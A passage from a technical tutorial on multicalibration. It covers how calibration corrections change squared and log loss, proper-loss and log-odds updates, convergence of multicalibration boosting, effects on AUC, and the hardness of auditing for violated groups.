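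E[(y − f0)²] = E[(y − f)²] + 2E[(y − f)(f − f0)] + E[(f − f0)²]

To evaluate the middle term, sort people by their pair of predictions (v, u). For everyone with the same pair, f − f0 is the constant u − v, and y − f averages to zero because f is calibrated. The middle term therefore vanishes, and

E[(y − f0)²] − E[(y − f)²] = E[(f − f0)²]

Calibrating f0 lowers its squared loss by exactly the mean squared change in its predictions. The loss therefore falls unless calibration leaves f0 unchanged.

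The four-cell example satisfies the conditions because f0 has only one level set, the whole population, which is in C. The predictions change by +0.3 for people in both groups and by −0.1 in each of the other three cells. The mean squared change is (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01)/4 = 0.03, which equals the fall in loss from 0.25 to 0.22.

The equation has the form of Pythagoras's theorem, with the right angle at f between f0 and the true probabilities. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* proves it under a weaker condition, that the residual y − f has zero correlation with both f0 and f. This is enough to make the middle term zero, and it requires only two averages to be right instead of one for every pair of values of f0 and f. *Omnipredictors* (2021) gives an approximate version for weighted sums of the functions in C. If such a sum is far from the multicalibrated predictor, it must have a large squared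 loss.

A single exact correction that changes a share m of the predictions by ν lowers squared loss by mν², which is the mean squared change in predictions. Multicalibration gradient boosting fits a model in each round instead of shifting a category. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) proves that each round similarly lowers training loss by an amount proportional to the mean squared change in predictions, up to the error of the fitting step.

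But the equation for the whole run can fail if the level sets of f0 are not in C. In the earlier example, f0 predicts 0.3 for half the population and 0.7 for the other half. These predictions are correct outside the group G but swapped inside it, and the squared loss of f0 is 0.29.

| Run | Final loss | Fall in loss | Mean squared change from f0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population first | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
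| G first | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| G first, with f0's level sets in C | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the second run, everyone in G ends at 0.5. In the level set where f0 was 0.3, only the members of G are now at 0.5, and their true probability is 0.7. The final predictor is therefore not calibrated on that level set, so the fall in loss differs from the squared change. The per-correction gains still add up to 0.06, as they must.

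Adding the level sets of f0 to C exposes this remaining error, which the procedure could not find with the original collection. The procedure now raises the predictions for members of G who started at 0.3 to 0.7, and lowers the predictions for those who started at 0.7 to 0.3. This brings the loss down to the irreducible 0.21. Adding these groups can therefore be worthwhile even when the run starts from f0, but it does not guarantee the best result. If the procedure visits the whole population first, every prediction still ends at 0.5, and each level set of f0 passes the check because its average outcome is also 0.5.

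### The approximate version

With approximate calibration, the middle term is no longer zero, but it cannot be very negative. Lemma 5.2 states that if f is α-multicalibrated on the level sets of f0, then

E[(y − f0)²] − E[(y − f)²] ≥ E[(f − f0)²] − (4α + λ)

The slack has three sources:

- The definition lets us set aside an α share of each level set. These people can contribute up to α to the average of (y − f)(f − f0), since neither factor is ever larger than 1 in size.
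- For everyone else, the average outcome may differ from the prediction by up to α, which contributes another α. The term appears twice in the expansion, so these two sources together account for 4α.
- Predictions of f0 within one level set differ from the midpoint of the interval by up to λ/2. Treating them as equal costs at most λ after doubling.

The 4α − λ in the last lines of the printed proof is a sign error, but the statement of the lemma is correct.

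Setting λ = α gives a slack of 5α, which is enough for the accuracy bound in Theorem 5.1. The theorem also states that a small circuit can compute the predictor. To keep the circuit small, the proof excludes level sets of f0 that each hold less than an αλ share of the population. There are at most 1/λ of these sets, so together they hold at most an α share of the population, and excluding them raises the slack to 6α.

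The lemma guarantees an improvement only if the mean squared change in the predictions exceeds 4α + λ. Even with α = λ = 0.01, this requires a root-mean-square change of more than 0.22, which is large for a reasonably accurate base model. For smaller changes, the lemma only limits how much the squared loss can increase.

However, it applies to each level set of f0 separately, unlike the first guarantee. For instance, among people whose f0 prediction was near 0.9, the average squared error cannot rise by more than the slack. A run that starts from f0 without the extra groups could in principle increase the error for these people in exchange for a larger reduction elsewhere.

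### What rounding and averaging cost

Step 7 of the procedure gives everyone in a level set the level set's average prediction. This is not a correction in the sense above, because it does not respond to a bias, and it can raise squared loss. Within one level set, the mean squared error changes by

2 Cov(y, f) − Var(f)

where both quantities refer to the members of that level set. If the differences between their predictions have nothing to do with the outcomes, the covariance is zero and averaging helps. If the predictions are exactly right, the covariance equals the variance and the error rises by Var(f), which is at most λ²/4.

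The worst case is a level set whose predictions rank members correctly but understate the differences between their true probabilities. Suppose half its members have a prediction of 0.5 and a true probability of 0.1, and the other half have a prediction just under 0.6 and a true probability of 1. The average prediction and the average outcome are both about 0.55, so there is no violation. Moving everyone to 0.55 raises the mean squared error by about 0.0425. In general, the increase is at most λ/2 − λ²/4, or 0.0475 for λ = 0.1.

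So loss is guaranteed not to rise above that of f0 only for the predictor before step 7. If f0 is already multicalibrated, no corrections offset the averaging, and the output can have slightly higher loss than f0. Anyone who cares more about loss than about a small set of output values can leave out step 7. The predictor then still has the right average, within α, in every sufficiently large category, but not at every single prediction value.

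Rounding at the start can also raise squared loss. Roth rounds f0 to a grid with spacing α before the first correction, where α is the tolerance in a somewhat different definition of multicalibration. If f0 is badly calibrated, this can raise the loss by as much as α + α²/4, while each correction lowers it by at least α²/4. With α = 0.1, rounding can add up to 0.1025 and a correction is only guaranteed to remove 0.0025, so it could take 41 corrections before the loss is certain to be no higher than that of the original f0. Kanade adds the same caveat to the claim that calibration only lowers squared error, and shows that rounding down to multiples of some δ raises the error by at most 2δ. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) analyses a method that fits a new model in each round and rounds only the final predictor, because the guarantees of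 standard boosting methods are sensitive in practice to how finely they round along the way.

### Who can end up with worse predictions

A correction can lower the average loss and still make the predictions worse for some people. In the four-cell example, the prediction for everyone in neither group moves from 0.5 to 0.4. Half of these people have a true probability of 0.6, so their excess squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.04. They make up an eighth of the population, and no further pass will help them because no group in C isolates them.

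A correction can raise squared loss on a group even if that group belongs to C. Return to the example with 0.3 and 0.7, and let C contain the whole population, G, and everyone outside G. If we visit the whole population first, all predictions move to 0.5. Squared loss falls from 0.37 to 0.25 inside G, but rises from 0.21 to 0.25 outside G, the half of the population where f0 was exactly right. Total loss falls from 0.29 to 0.25. The predictor is not yet calibrated on G or outside it, so further corrections are needed.

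We can rule this out for a particular group by adding to C the group's intersections with the level sets of f0. The proof of Lemma 5.2 then works inside the group, so the group's loss cannot rise by more than the slack. In the example, the procedure would find that the people outside G who started at 0.3 have an average outcome of 0.3, and would move their predictions back to 0.3. Each group we protect requires up to 1/λ additional groups, which are smaller than the original and so need more data.

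## Which other losses are safe

The proofs so far concern squared loss, but people train and compare many models on log loss, which is −ln f when the outcome is 1 and −ln(1 − f) when it is 0. In the introduction to their paper on neural networks, Błasiok and colleagues credit the Hébert-Johnson procedure with making any predictor multicalibrated so that "the squared loss (or any proper loss) only decreases". The original paper, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proves this only for squared error. It says that much of its analysis would work with any Bregman divergence, the kind of distance associated with a proper loss, but its only example is a weighted form of squared error. Whether the claim holds for every proper loss depends on how a correction changes the predictions inside a category.

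### Categories with one common prediction

Write ℓ(y, v) for the loss from predicting v when the outcome is y. If the event has probability q, the expected loss is

L(q, v) = qℓ(1, v) + (1 − q)ℓ(0, v)

The loss is proper if, for every q, no prediction has a lower expected loss than v = q. It is strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher expected loss. For log loss, the derivative of L with respect to v is (v − q)/(v(1 − v)), which is negative when v < q and positive when v > q, so log loss is strictly proper.

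If everyone in a category has the same prediction v and the average outcome is r, then a share r of the members have the loss ℓ(1, v) and the rest have ℓ(0, v). The average loss is therefore L(r, v), however much the members' true probabilities differ. Replacing v with r changes this to L(r, r), which is no larger, by the definition of a proper loss. Predictions outside the category stay the same, so the correction cannot raise any proper loss, and it lowers every strictly proper one unless v was already equal to r.

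*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) applies this argument to whole level sets. It shows that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its predictions can lower a given strictly proper loss.

The argument needs a proper loss, and absolute error, |y − v|, is not proper. If everyone in a category has the prediction 0.2 and 30% have the outcome, the mean absolute error is 0.38. Correcting the prediction to 0.3 raises the error to 0.42.

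The variant that keeps all predictions on a grid always has one common value per category, but it rounds the new value, which can break the guarantee. If the grid has a spacing of 0.01 and includes 0, an average outcome of 0.004 is rounded to a prediction of 0. The log loss is then infinite, because some members have the outcome. A grid of interval midpoints avoids this.

### The gain as a Bregman divergence

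For a convex function φ, the Bregman divergence is

D(r, v) = φ(r) − φ(v) − φ′(v)(r − v)

This is the height of φ(r) above the tangent line to φ at v. It is never negative, because a convex function lies on or above its tangents.

The gain from the correction, L(r, v) − L(r, r), is the divergence for φ(q) = −L(q, q), the negative of the lowest achievable expected loss. For fixed v, L(q, v) is a straight line in q. Because the loss is proper, this line never falls below the curve L(q, q), and it meets the curve at q = v, so it is the tangent there. The gain is the gap between the line and the curve at q = r.

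For squared loss, L(q, q) = q(1 − q) and the divergence is (r − v)², which gives the gain mν² from the previous section. For log loss it is

D(r, v) = r ln(r/v) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − v))

also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A category with a share m of the population gains mD(r, v). The split into excess and irreducible loss also carries over: expected loss is the mean of D(p*, f) plus the mean of L(p*, p*).

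In the four-cell example, each corrected category had a single prediction, so every proper loss falls at every step.

| Correction | Change | Share | Fall in squared loss | Fall in log loss | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (f0) | – | – | – | – | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 1/2 | 0.005 | 0.0101 | 0.683 |
| 2 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 1/4 | 0.01 | 0.0229 | 0.660 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 0.4 | 1/4 | 0.01 | 0.0203 | 0.640 |
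| 4 | 0.5 to 0.4 | 1/2 | 0.005 | 0.0101 | 0.630 |

The irreducible log loss is 0.608, and the remaining 0.022 comes from the people in neither group. Corrections 2 and 3 reduce squared loss by the same amount, but the one that moves predictions towards 1 reduces log loss more. Corrections of this type always reduce log loss by at least twice as much as squared loss, because the second derivative of φ is 1/(q(1 − q)) for log loss, which is at least 4, and 2 for squared loss.

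### Where a common shift fails

The original procedure shifts every prediction in a category by the same amount, even if those predictions differ, and we cannot tell from the definition of a proper loss how this changes the average loss.

An update that lowers squared error can make log loss infinite. Suppose one level set holds predictions of 0.01 and 0.09 in equal parts, with true probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05. The average prediction is 0.05 and the average outcome is 0.03, so at a tolerance of 0.01 the procedure lowers every prediction by 0.02. The higher prediction becomes 0.07, and the lower one becomes −0.01, which is clipped to 0. Excess squared error falls from 0.0008 to 0.00025. But 1% of the people with a prediction of 0 will have the outcome, so log loss rises from 0.133 to infinity.

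Clipping at 0.001 instead of 0 keeps log loss finite, but the loss still rises, to 0.136. Taking a smaller step does not always help. If we change the true probabilities to 0.02 and 0.05, the average prediction is too high by 0.015, yet shifting the predictions down by any amount raises log loss.

The derivative of L(q, v) with respect to v is φ″(v)(v − q), so a small common shift changes the average loss in proportion to the average of φ″(f)(f − p*). The procedure uses the plain average of f − p*. For squared loss, φ″ is constant, so the two averages have the same sign. For log loss, φ″ is about 101 at 0.01 and 12 at 0.09, so an error at the lower prediction counts about eight times as much, and the two averages can have different signs.

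Shifting different predictions by the same amount can also raise a loss that counts wrong decisions. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 50%, and the loss is 1 for each approved borrower who would default and each rejected one who would repay. This loss is proper, though not strictly, so it cannot rise when a prediction shared by a whole group is replaced by the group's average outcome. But suppose half of a category has a prediction of 0.51 and a true probability of 0.51, and the other half has a prediction of 0.59 and a true probability of 0.53. Shifting both predictions by −0.03 halves the excess squared error, but it also moves the first half to 0.48, below the cutoff. The lender now rejects that half, and the share of wrong decisions rises from 48% to 49%.

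The final averaging over level sets also increases log loss more than squared loss. If the prediction is 0.001 for half of a level set and 0.099 for the other half, and both are correct, replacing both with their average, 0.05, raises squared loss by 0.0024 and log loss by 0.033.

So the statement about any proper loss holds when each correction replaces one common value, but it is false for the procedure as originally published. Błasiok and colleagues report a related failure in their paper on proper losses. They show that a smooth adjustment of the predictions can lower squared loss by at most twice a measure of calibration error. For log loss, the reduction can be arbitrarily larger than the calibration error.

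Suppose everyone has a true probability of 0.001 and receives the same prediction v, where v is between 0 and 0.001. The bias is at most 0.001, so the predictor passes a multicalibration check with a tolerance of 0.05. But its expected log loss grows without limit as v approaches 0, so multicalibration within a tolerance does not bound log loss.

### Taking the step in log-odds

The repair is to shift the log-odds instead of the probability. The log-odds of a prediction f are t = ln(f/(1 − f)), and f = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Every real t gives a prediction strictly between 0 and 1, so we no longer need to clip. As a function of t, log loss is

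ln(1 + e^t) − yt

Its first derivative is f − y, without the uneven weights. Its second derivative is f(1 − f), which is at most 1/4.

As before, let c be a test function and κ its correlation with the residual. Add ηc to the log-odds. Because the second derivative is at most 1/4, each person's loss changes by at most

−ηc(y − f) + η²c²/8

Averaging over the population, and using c² ≤ 1, the change is at most −ηκ + η²/8. This bound is lowest at η = 4κ, where it equals −4κ² + 2κ² = −2κ², so adding 4κc to the log-odds lowers log loss by at least 2κ². By the same argument, for a category with share m and mean residual ν, adding 4ν to the log-odds of its members lowers log loss over the population by at least 2mν².

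In the example with predictions of 0.01 and 0.09 and true probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, ν is −0.02, so we subtract 0.08 from the log-odds. The predictions become 0.0092 and 0.0837, and log loss falls from 0.1330 to 0.1315. The average prediction only drops to 0.046, when it should be 0.03. The curvature reaches 1/4 only at f = 1/2 and is much lower near 0, so using 1/4 as the bound makes the step smaller than necessary here.

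A better choice is the log-odds shift that makes the average prediction in the category equal to the average outcome. Log loss is convex in the shift, and its slope is the average of f − y, so this shift minimises log loss. In the example, the shift is −0.546, which gives predictions of 0.0058 and 0.0542 and a log loss of 0.1280, close to the irreducible 0.1273. A one-dimensional search finds the shift quickly. If everyone in the category has the same outcome in the calibration sample, no finite shift makes the averages equal, and we have to cap the step. MCGrad, a boosting method described in a later section, also corrects predictions in log-odds.

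This repair can increase squared loss. Suppose half of a category has a prediction of 0.02 and a true probability of 0, and the other half has a prediction of 0.09 and a true probability of 0.1. The best log-odds shift moves the predictions to about 0.018 and 0.082. Log loss falls slightly, from 0.1729 to 0.1727, but excess squared error rises from 0.00025 to 0.00033. Anyone who cares about both losses has to check both, or use corrections that apply only to cases with the same prediction.

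### A separate scale for each proper loss

Log loss is one case of a general rule, which Błasiok and colleagues set out in Appendix B of the neural-network paper. For any proper loss, define

d(v) = ℓ(0, v) − ℓ(1, v)

On this scale, the loss has the form ψ(d) − yd for some convex function ψ, and where ψ is differentiable, its slope at d(v) is the prediction v. For log loss, d is the log-odds. For squared loss, d is 2v − 1, a linear function of the probability. Shifting every probability by the same amount therefore shifts every d by the same amount, which is why a common shift of the probabilities works for squared loss.

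If the second derivative of ψ is at most K, then adding (κ/K)c to d lowers the loss by at least κ²/(2K). The proof is the one just given for log loss, with K in place of 1/4. Squared loss has K = 1/2, so the gain is at least κ², as in the previous section. The lender's count of wrong decisions has no such K, because the loss jumps when a prediction crosses the cutoff, and this gives its ψ kinks.

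Błasiok and colleagues use this to extend their theorem on neural networks to log loss, for networks that output log-odds. The original proof relied on squared loss lying between 0 and 1, and log loss has no upper limit. However, the proof only requires a starting predictor whose loss can be reduced by at most a fixed amount. Predicting 1/2 for everyone meets this requirement, since its log loss is ln 2 (about 0.69) and log loss cannot fall below 0, so the rest of the argument still applies.

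The appendix therefore supports a narrower claim than the introduction makes. For each proper loss with bounded curvature, some version of the procedure lowers that loss at every correction, but the version depends on the loss.

### The limit of a long run

In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) study where a run ends up for general convex losses, which a bound on the gain from each correction does not show. They replace the residual with the score, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output, and call a predictor multicalibrated if no test in the class correlates noticeably with the score. For log loss with log-odds as the output, the score is f − y, so this is the usual condition. For other losses, the condition can differ. Exponential loss is also common in classification, but its score weights confident mistakes much more heavily, so a predictor can meet the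 condition without its probabilities matching frequencies.

In each round, an auditor proposes test functions, and the method selects the one that correlates most with the score and subtracts a multiple of it from the output. Let F be the set of all weighted sums of the auditor's tests, together with the limits of such sums. Ye and Li prove that, under conditions discussed below, the loss never rises and the output converges to the point in f0 + F with the lowest loss. They describe this limit as a Bregman projection, meaning the point in f0 + F with the smallest divergence from the best possible predictor. The divergence is defined from the expected loss of the whole predictor. The derivative of that loss is zero at the best predictor, so the divergence equals the excess loss, and the same point minimizes both. For squared loss, the limit is the ordinary orthogonal projection.

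Suppose the tests on the four cells are fixed as membership in A, membership in B and the constant function. With log loss, the limit is the logistic regression on the two memberships, which gives the same uncalibrated predictions as the multiaccuracy loop. Its log loss is 0.652, compared with 0.630 for the procedure that splits groups by level set. So minimizing loss over f0 + F need not produce a calibrated predictor. Błasiok and colleagues give another example in their paper on proper losses, with one feature and two overlapping uniform distributions, where even the best logistic regression is severely miscalibrated.

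The theorem has three main conditions:

- **The loss has bounded curvature.** This is true of log loss in log-odds.
- **The corrections add up to something finite.** Ye and Li assume this convergence, so the theorem identifies a limit if there is one. With log loss there may be none: if everyone in some group has the outcome, the best log-odds for that group are infinite.
- **The auditor always finds a good enough test.** Its correlation with the score, relative to the test's size, must be at least a fixed fraction ρ of the largest available in F.

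The last condition is hard to meet when the tests depend on the current level sets. In the earlier example with two predictions swapped inside G, a run that starts by correcting the whole population stops with everyone at 0.5. F still contains the tests that split G by starting prediction, and these would lower the loss further. But the auditor can no longer build them because everyone now has the same prediction, so the condition fails and the theorem does not apply to this run. Ye and Li's algorithm can avoid this by keeping the level sets of f0 throughout, but the final predictor may then be uncalibrated on its own level sets.

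How fast the loss approaches its limit depends on the shape of the loss. Ye and Li prove three rates, and each also requires the auditor to keep finding useful tests.

| Condition on the loss | Excess over the limit after B rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded curvature, with outputs within a fixed distance of the limit | at most proportional to 1/B | log loss in log-odds |
| Bounded curvature, and a slope that stays large while the loss is far from its limit | shrinks by a constant factor each round | squared loss |
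| Convex only, with outputs within a fixed distance of the limit | proportional to 1/√B, for the average of the outputs | exponential loss |

For log loss, the first bound is R²/(2ρ²B), where R is the largest distance from the limit. The slope condition in the second row, called the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, requires half the square of the largest correlation with the score to be at least μ times the excess loss, for some positive μ. For squared loss, Ye and Li derive μ = 1/4, so each round multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ρ²/4. But their formula for the excess, half the squared distance to the limit, gives μ = 1 and the faster factor 1 − ρ². Log loss has this geometric rate only if the predictions stay away from 0 and 1, because its curvature in log-odds vanishes at both ends. The third rate requires tests that match the score more and more closely on average.

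Clipping the output to an allowed range never raises squared loss on the range from 0 to 1, but it can raise the loss for other convex losses and ranges. Ye and Li also correct earlier analyses, which assumed that clipping never raises the loss. Their theorem for the clipped version instead assumes that clipping has no effect after finitely many rounds and that the limit lies strictly inside the range.

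### Ranking measures

None of these arguments apply to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half. AUC compares pairs of people, so it is not an average of one loss per person. A correction that lowers every strictly proper loss can still lower AUC.

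Suppose half the population has a prediction of 0.4 and a true probability of 0.6, and the other half has a prediction of 0.5 and a true probability of 0.9. Both halves are in C. The predictions are too low but in the right order, and the AUC is 0.70. Correcting the first half to 0.6 puts it above the second half, which reverses the ranking and lowers the AUC to 0.30. Correcting the second half to 0.9 restores the AUC to 0.70, but if the procedure stops before that correction, the ranking stays reversed.

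A completed run can also lower AUC, because the final averaging creates ties. In one example, a single level set contains the whole population, which is also the only group in C. Half the people have a prediction of 0.51 and a true probability of 0.4, and the other half have a prediction of 0.59 and a true probability of 0.7. The average prediction and the average outcome are both 0.55, so the procedure finds no violation. Averaging then gives everyone a prediction of 0.55, and the AUC falls from 0.65 to 0.5.

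## Finding the group to correct

An auditor finds each category before we correct it. The auditor can be anything from a loop over a list of groups to a trained model, and this choice determines how long the search takes and which biases it can find.

### Looping over a list

If the list of groups is short, we can check every group in every level set. One pass covers |C|/λ categories, so running time grows linearly with the size of C. Fifty groups and ten level sets need only 500 comparisons.

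The collections that motivated multicalibration are much larger. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* gives as one example all groups defined by combining four features. If each person has 100 yes/no features, there are about 63 million such groups. A pass over ten level sets then involves checking about 630 million categories, and a run usually takes several passes. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of |C|, so computation becomes a problem long before the amount of data does.

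### Turning the search into a learning problem

Theorem 4.2 in the same paper replaces the loop with a weak agnostic learner. Each group corresponds to a function c that is +1 for members and −1 for everyone else, and each person has a label z between −1 and 1. The correlation of c with the labels is E[cz]. The learner has two positive parameters, a threshold θ and a smaller guarantee τ. If some group in C has a correlation above θ, the learner returns a function h, with values between −1 and 1, whose correlation is above τ. This h need not be a group in C. If no group has a correlation above θ, the learner may return anything.

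*Omnipredictors* illustrates the assumption with yes/no labels. If some function in the class gets 70% of the labels right, the learner must find one that gets 51% right. (The paper prints these figures as losses, but they only make sense as accuracies.) These accuracies correspond to correlations of 0.4 and 0.02.

The search then goes as follows:

1. Calibrate each level set as a whole. If its average prediction differs from its average outcome, shift everyone in it by the difference.
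2. Pick a level set. Skip it if it holds less than an αλγ share of the population, because it is then too small to contain a category that counts.
3. Give everyone in the level set the label (f − y)/2 and everyone else the label 0.
4. Run the learner on these labels, and again with all signs reversed, since a group's predictions may be too high or too low.
5. If the first run returns an h with a correlation above τ, subtract a small multiple of h from the predictions in this level set. If the second run does, add it instead. Clip the predictions and return to step 1.
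6. Stop when no level set yields such an h.

Each search takes at most two runs per level set, or 20 runs with λ = 0.1, however many groups C contains.

To see why a violated group correlates with the labels, let s be the category's share of the population and b its average of f − y. Let m and B be the same quantities for the whole level set. The function c is +1 on the category and −1 on the rest of the level set, and the labels are 0 everywhere else, so

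E[cz] = ½sb − ½(mB − sb) = sb − mB/2

Step 1 removes the second term. Suppose the category is half of the level set, and every prediction in the level set is 0.1 too high. Then m = 2s and B = b, so the two terms cancel. The group's correlation with the labels is zero despite its bias of 0.1, and the learner is not guaranteed to return anything useful. Once the level set is calibrated, B is zero and the correlation is sb.

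By the earlier formula for test functions, a step along h lowers squared loss even if h is not the indicator of a group. We set h to 0 outside the level set, whose share of the population is m. The labels are halved residuals, so E[h(f − y)] is above 2τ, and subtracting (2τ/m)h lowers squared loss by at least 4τ²/m. The printed proof uses a step of order τ/(αλγ), which can overshoot and raise the loss when the level set is much larger than the smallest category. Dividing by m avoids this.

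In the four-cell example, everyone starts at 0.5 and half the population has the outcome, so step 1 changes nothing. Groups A and B each have a correlation of 0.05 with the reversed labels. Suppose the learner returns the average of their two functions, which is 1 for people in both groups, 0 for people in exactly one and −1 for people in neither. This function is not in C, but its correlation is also 0.05. The best step along it moves the predictions to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 and reduces squared loss from 0.25 to 0.23, four times the reduction from correcting A alone. Each of the three level sets is then off by 0.1, and step 1 moves them to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. The loop over groups took four corrections to reach the same predictor.

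### How sensitive the learner has to be

A violated category has a bias of at least α and a share of at least αλγ, so its correlation with the labels is at least α²λγ. Theorem 4.2 requires the learner to respond at half that level, θ = α²λγ/2, to allow for sampling error. With α = λ = γ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.00005, which is 1/8,000 of the 0.4 correlation in the *Omnipredictors* illustration.

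For example, a level set might contain 10% of the population, with predictions near 0.5. In a sample of a million people, chance alone typically moves the correlation of any fixed ±1 function with the labels by about 0.00008, which is more than the threshold. The smallest category that counts would have about 1,000 members in that sample. A bias of 0.1 in that category is about six standard errors, so anyone who already suspected the group could easily detect it. The bias is harder to detect with a ±1 function because the other 99,000 people in the level set add noise to the correlation. A function that is 0 outside the group, like a single leaf of a decision tree, does not pick up that noise.

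No one can guarantee that an off-the-shelf learner will succeed at such a threshold. Practitioners therefore follow the theorem's procedure of fitting a model to the residuals and stepping against it, but without the theorem's guarantee.

### Why the search is hard in general

Conversely, an efficient algorithm for learning multicalibrated predictors gives an efficient weak agnostic learner (Theorem 4.4). To learn yes/no outcomes y, we train a predictor f that is multicalibrated on C and on the whole population, then predict yes (+1) where f is above 1/2 and no (−1) where it is below. We score any such rule by its correlation with 2y − 1, which is 1 if the rule is always right and −1 if it is always wrong.

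Suppose f is perfectly multicalibrated. The argument has two parts:

- Among people with the prediction v, a share v has the outcome, so answering with the sign of v − 1/2 scores |2v − 1|. The rule's overall score is the average of |2f − 1|.
- For any group function c, the score E[c(2y − 1)] equals E[c(2f − 1)], because the average prediction is right both inside and outside the group. Since c is ±1, this cannot exceed the average of |2f − 1|.

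So answering yes when the prediction is above 1/2, and no otherwise, is right at least as often as answering yes only for the members of any one group in C. In the four-cell example, the final predictions are 0.8 for people in both groups and 0.4 for everyone else, so this means answering yes only for people in both groups. That is right for 65% of people, whereas answering yes only for members of A, or only for members of B, is right for 60%.

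The theorem has to allow for approximate multicalibration, and for groups smaller than γ, where f has no guarantee. If a group is that small, its function is −1 almost everywhere, so the constant −1 loses at most 2γ. A constant answer also works if the labels lean clearly one way. In the remaining case, the sign rule achieves at least θ/4 − 4α. This is useful only if α is below θ/16, so a predictor with α = 0.01 helps only with correlations above 0.16.

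Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that the two problems are equally hard, up to polynomial factors in the parameters. This is a problem for rich collections, because agnostic learning is notoriously difficult. Suppose C is a collection of pseudorandom functions, each determined by a secret key of n bits, so that |C| = 2ⁿ. If the outcomes follow one of these functions, membership in a single group in C predicts every outcome perfectly. But without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the outcomes from coin flips. Under such cryptographic assumptions, they state that any method needs time of at least |C|^t for some constant t > 0. A method that works for every collection may beat the loop's linear time, but it cannot avoid a polynomial dependence on |C|. Faster searches have to exploit structure in C or in p*.

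Measuring how far a predictor is from multicalibration can be harder than producing a multicalibrated one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* assumes an empirical risk minimisation (ERM) oracle, a routine that finds the group function most correlated with any given labels. In worst-group expected calibration error (ECE), a group's bias can have a different sign at each prediction value, so the exact calculation tries every pattern of signs. This takes 2^m oracle calls for m values, or 1,024 for ten values and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. The paper proves that for some collections of group functions even a close approximation is NP-hard, although the oracle runs in linear time.

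The search in Theorem 4.2 avoids this difficulty by handling one level set at a time. We can measure error the same way, finding the worst group for each value separately and adding up the biases. This sum is the swap multicalibration error, and computing it takes only 2m calls. It is never smaller than worst-group ECE, so a low value is good evidence that the predictor is multicalibrated. A high value is harder to interpret, since the swap error can be up to m times as large as worst-group ECE.

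### Auditors in practice

In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) use ordinary regression models as auditors. They fit the residuals with either ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) or a decision tree. In each round they fit the model three times, once to everyone, once to people whose base prediction is at most 1/2, and once to the rest. They use the fit that correlates most with the residuals, and stop when that correlation is at most α.

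A predictor passes an audit if the function returned by the auditing algorithm has a correlation of at most α with the residuals, so a pass may only mean that the auditor is weak. Suppose every prediction is 0.5, and the true probability is 0.7 for people with exactly one of two independent features and 0.3 for everyone else, where each feature is present in half the population. Neither a ridge regression on the two features nor a tree with one split detects the error, because the average residual is zero whichever feature we condition on. A tree with two levels of splits could represent the pattern, but most tree algorithms choose one split at a time. Since the first split brings no improvement, such an algorithm may stop at the root, even though every prediction is off by 0.2.

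Ye and Li compared auditors in a simulation with five continuous features and two binary ones, which represented gender and ethnicity. The simplest auditor added a constant within each prediction interval. Without explicit groups, it barely reduced bias or squared error, and after a few rounds it tended to increase the excess risk. Linear and tree auditors reduced bias and squared error much more. When Ye and Li split the data into the four demographic groups, the constant auditor also reduced bias noticeably, but still did little for squared error. So a simple auditor can be good enough if the right groups have already been specified.

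How well auditing works also depends on the features given to the auditor. For a model that detects gender from photographs, Kim and colleagues found that auditing worked better with image features from a separate network, trained without labels, than with the model's own internal features. A plausible reason is that a model's own features leave out some of the information that would reveal its mistakes.

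Ye and Li prove that stopping when the auditor finds nothing guarantees multicalibration, but their result again requires an auditor that always finds a fixed fraction of the largest violation, and in practice nobody knows that fraction. If it is one tenth and the run stops at a tolerance of 0.01, other tests can still have correlations of up to 0.2, relative to their size.

Repeatedly running an auditor that misses weak correlations does not make it detect them. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves this under a standard cryptographic assumption: for some classes, there is a learner that detects correlations just above a given threshold, but no efficient learner that detects them at the threshold itself. The paper also shows that a learner with threshold θ cannot in general bring the multiaccuracy error below θ/2.

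An auditor can also be too expressive. A deep enough tree will find a correlation with the residuals in any sample, even pure noise, and Kim and colleagues warn that their procedure eventually overfits with such an auditor. Ye and Li's algorithm fits the auditor on one part of the data and measures the violation on another, which rules out many of these spurious correlations.

One way to learn what an auditor can miss is to add 0.1 to the predictions for a known group, leave the group's name out of the features, and see whether the auditor finds the bias. It also makes sense to check the most important groups one by one, whatever model searches for the rest.

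### Multiaccuracy as a cheaper target

The search is simpler if we only need multiaccuracy, because we can run the learner once on the residuals of the whole population instead of once for each level set. According to Casacuberta and colleagues, the number of calls to the learner grows as 1/τ² for multiaccuracy and as 1/(θ²τ⁴) for multicalibration. With θ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, and ignoring constants, multiaccuracy takes 400 calls and multicalibration takes 16 million. Many ordinary models are multiaccurate without post-processing. For example, a linear or logistic regression that includes the group memberships as features, fitted without a penalty, already has the correct average prediction on each group.

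But a multiaccurate predictor can be useless. In a simplified version of the paper's example, each person has three independent yes/no features, and the outcome is their majority value. C contains every group defined by the first two features. The predictor also takes the majority, but with the third feature flipped. When the first two features agree, the third does not matter and the predictor is right. When they disagree, the predictor is always wrong, but it errs equally often in each direction, so its average prediction equals the average outcome on every group in C.

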